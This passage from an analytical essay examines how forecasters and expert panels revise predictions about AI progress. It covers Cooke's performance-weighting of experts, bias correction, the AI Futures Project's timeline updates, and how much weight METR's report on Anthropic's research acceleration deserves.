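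| A language model solves problem 3 or 6, or finds a creative solution | At least a leap in writing proofs | 5% | Both models solved problem 3 |

The author's forecast was poor. It gave the last outcome a 5 per cent chance, and that outcome happened, for a Brier score of 0.90. The two AlphaProof forecasts can't be scored, because they applied only if Google released a result. The author had allowed for this, suspecting that Google might publish AlphaProof's score only if it was impressive.

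The interpretation held up better. The guide had warned that a gold would not be evidence of creativity, and Epoch's later verdict that the solved problems had required no new capabilities is consistent with that. The verdict is harder to square with the guide's statement that solving problem 3 or 6 would be at least a leap in writing proofs. The author had used a problem's place in the contest as a sign of its difficulty, but problem 3 was unusually easy that year. The guide had also said that people would need to look at the individual problems, so Epoch's milder verdict was fair. Still, a sceptic could complain that Epoch had made an exception afterwards. Epoch could have avoided this complaint by defining a hard problem in advance as one that, say, fewer than 5 per cent of contestants solved.

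The guide also didn't specify how much anyone should update. Christiano had done that for his Olympiad bet with Yudkowsky by writing down his probabilities for transformative AI with and without an AI gold medal. To combine the two approaches, a forecaster would list the possible outcomes before the contest, estimate how likely each is under the rival theories, and calculate the resulting updates.

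METR (2025) tried something similar with the Forecasting Research Institute to study whether AI will speed up AI research. They asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how much acceleration they would expect if AI systems achieved various hypothetical test results. If a forecaster gives the same answer for a high score and a low one, researchers learn before paying to run the test that it can't change that person's mind.

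### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

In the example with A, Owen assumed a 50 per cent chance that A was skilled. In a 1991 book, Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, set out a method he had developed for replacing such assumptions with measurements. Researchers have since applied it to volcanic eruptions, nuclear accidents and melting ice sheets, where decisions depend on experts because data are scarce.

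Each expert answers two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones that matter. The calibration questions are from the same field, and the organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For every question, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The true answer should have a 5 per cent chance of falling below the low value, a 45 per cent chance of falling between the low and middle values, 45 per cent between middle and high, and 5 per cent above the high value. The organisers then compare these shares with the actual ones:

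D = 2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

N is the number of calibration questions, s is the actual share of answers in each of the four ranges and p is the expected share. D is zero for a perfect match and grows as the mismatch grows. The expert's calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large through bad luck. Experts also receive an information score, which is higher when their ranges are narrower. Their weight in the pooled forecast is

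weight = calibration score × information score

and the organisers can set a cutoff below which an expert gets no weight at all.

Suppose a cautious expert answers ten calibration questions. One true answer falls below her low value, four fall between her low and middle values, and five between her middle and high values. Her calibration score is 0.68. A bolder expert gives narrower ranges, and four true answers fall outside them, two at each end. The other six are split evenly above and below his middle values. His calibration score is 0.10. If his narrower ranges give him twice her information score, she gets 77 per cent of the weight and he gets 23. A simple average would give each of them half.

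Weights can look good because the organisers test them on the same questions they used to set them. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke checked 33 studies by cross-validation. They set the weights with 80 per cent of the calibration questions, scored the result on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but somewhat less well calibrated.

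Cooke was helping to test his own method, and not everyone had found the same advantage. In 2008 Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, left out one calibration question at a time in a smaller set of studies and found no reliable improvement over equal weights. Cooke replied that this procedure was biased against performance weighting. Because the held-out questions came from the same studies, the 2017 results are good evidence that the method helps when the calibration questions resemble the target questions, but they don't show whether it helps when the two sets differ.

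The main difficulty with using the method for long-term questions about AI is finding suitable test questions. An expert on volcanoes can estimate unpublished measurements from a similar volcano, but there is no earlier case of AI taking over a company's research. Historical questions about AI are little use because specialists already know most of the answers. New benchmark scores avoid that problem, but in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk. Ten benchmarks that all depend on the same models may also amount to only two or three independent tests, but the calibration score counts them as ten.

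Forecasting skill may not carry over even when the type of question changes only a little. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested systems from about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, they did significantly worse. Many of the most useful questions about long-term AI progress are also conditional. If weights based on ordinary questions can mislead about conditional questions on similar subjects, weights based on questions about next year's benchmark scores could mislead badly about the 2040s.

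The best calibration questions for weighting either experts or the worldviews in Ngo's parliament would probably be ones that resolve within a year or two and on which the rival theories disagree, such as how much AI is speeding up research inside AI companies. Until there are a few dozen such questions, equal weights are hard to beat for distant questions, and performance weights make more sense for questions about next year.

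### Correcting a known bias

If a forecaster is usually wrong in the same direction, an observer can adjust the forecast and still learn from it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. He reports that superforecasters and the public had expected far too little progress, AI experts somewhat too little, and the heads of AI companies slightly too much. He suggests that people would have done well to assume that what the company heads expected within six months would take six to 18 months.

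The same group looks much worse when its predictions are counted as hits or misses. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks four of its five settled predictions as misses, including Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90 per cent of code and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are more likely than most to be exaggerated. It also marks a prediction that comes true three months late the same as one that never comes true, and Todd's correction depends on distinguishing the two.

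But Todd's factor of one to three comes from short-range predictions during a period of rapid progress. Nobody has tested it on predictions ten years ahead. He also had a stake in the result, because he was defending his own article against critics who said it repeated company hype. He does admit that his own forecasts also predicted slower progress than occurred.

### What moved the expert panel

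The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. Participants spread their probabilities over a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average expected level for each group:

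| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The figures for experts and superforecasters come from 264 people who answered both times. This matters because, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out, an average can also move when different people are answering. About 74 per cent stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15 per cent rose by more than one level and 11 per cent fell by more than one. The level that people considered most likely changed more noticeably. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, rose from 38 to 53 per cent.

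Despite the report's title, this shift concerns AI's importance, not when AGI will arrive. The report gives median dates for AGI of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, if it arrives this century, but no earlier answers to compare them with. The date question was also about when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, so the answers are partly forecasts of other people's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute had already corrected its account of another question of this type after readers found that it had misinterpreted the answers, according to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

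The report gives the size of the shift but no reasons for it, so we can't tell how much came from technical results and how much from trust in other forecasters. The superforecasters narrowed their gap with the experts from 0.36 levels to 0.17. They may have reacted to the same new models, or they may have deferred to the experts after forecasting AI poorly themselves. If they deferred, anyone who treats the two groups' forecasts as separate evidence will count the experts' views twice.

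AI progress had nearly overtaken another of the panel's forecasts before the survey closed. METR's time horizon at 80 per cent reliability was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3.1 hours.

### What moved AI Futures in April

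The AI Futures Project gives its reasons in more detail. It forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work also moved about a year and a half earlier.

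| Reason | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| METR's new set of tasks showed a faster trend | Technical |
| Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued that trend | Technical |
| Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough to lower the time horizon he thought an automated coder needed, from 3 years to 1 | Technical, but a personal judgement |
| Anthropic's coding tool reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue within nine months | Commercial |
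| Events were running at about 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027* | Track record |
| Some company researchers still expected automated AI research soon | Credibility |

Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their forecasts mainly for technical reasons, which led them to assume that time horizons were doubling every 4 months and every 4.5 months respectively, instead of every 5.5. The project put little weight on the company researchers' views, because many others expected slower progress, but it didn't ignore them. It argued that if nobody at the companies had thought an automated coder possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it. By conservation of expected evidence, the fact that some do think so must count slightly in favour. It can't count for much, since a large company will nearly always employ a few people who expect success soon.

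Several of the reasons overlap. Opus 4.6 contributed to the time-horizon trend, to Kokotajlo's decision to lower his requirement, and probably to the revenue. Counting it in both the trend and the requirement is fair if it was more useful than its measured horizon would suggest, because the trend doesn't capture that extra usefulness. But if it impressed Kokotajlo because its horizon was long, he counted the same result twice. He and Lifland could have checked which was true by writing down, before the model came out, how useful they expected a model with that horizon to be.

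Lifland and Kokotajlo nearly agreed about METR's trend. Most of the gap between their forecasts came from their estimates of the horizon an automated coder needs, which nobody has measured. In a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog, Lifland wrote that if Kokotajlo adopted his doubling time, the model's date would move from June to October 2028. If Kokotajlo also adopted his estimate of the required horizon, 125 years instead of 1, the date would move to December 2029. Lifland added that part of the remaining difference was a matter of "vibes".

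*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* treats a guess about how people will soon revise as a reason to revise now. That is sound if the guess rests on evidence they haven't yet taken into account, but the direction of their past revisions alone can mislead. Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, so an outsider who had simply extended their 2025 revisions would have moved in the wrong direction.

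### Deference inside a model, and a report from inside Anthropic

In August the project added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a simple version. Kokotajlo thought AI currently made programmers 2 times as fast and that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times. The model extrapolates the speed-up minus 1, which has to double about 4.2 times to rise from 1 to 19. After a correction, surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who both thought growth was slower.

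The simple model would put the automated coder in about November 2027 with 3.5 months and in May 2028 with 5, so Kokotajlo's deference to Lifland moves the date by up to six months. He had a good reason to defer, since answers to staff surveys are probably exaggerated. But Lifland's opinion is now part of Kokotajlo's estimate, so anyone who averages their forecasts gives Lifland more than half the weight.

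The largest revision of the year came in November, after METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029 at 50 per cent, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected one in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, and they named METR's report as the biggest reason. They calculated that the report implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of an acceleration that large by November had been less than 4 per cent.

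The finding was technical, but the forecasters received it largely as testimony. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, and that METR said the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal. METR's index also covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement. AI Futures used several other methods, most of which also pointed to 2027, but some of them extended Anthropic's figures on automation or its employees' estimates. If Anthropic's internal data are misleading, those methods may all be wrong for the same reason.

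Zvi thought people should have updated earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he asks why anyone needed METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress. He also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR's low expectations are a reason to give its report more weight than the companies' statements. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has a 90 per cent chance of announcing that AI is speeding up its research if this is true, and a 60 per cent chance if it is not, because the claim attracts investors. The announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Suppose also that a sceptical outside team with access to the data has a 70 per cent chance of reporting a large speed-up if it is real, and a 10 per cent chance if it is not, a ratio of 7. Someone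 who started at 50 per cent should move to 60 per cent after the announcement and then to 91 per cent after the report. In that case, a large update in November would not mean that the earlier estimate was a mistake.

Those numbers are based on the assumption that the team could have discovered it if the company was wrong. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* supports this assumption, reporting that METR had "unprecedented access to internal data" for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. But the data came from Anthropic, and METR accepts access to AI companies' models, though it takes no payment from them. If METR had only repeated Anthropic's figures, its report would have had a ratio of 1, and the right probability would still be 60 per cent.
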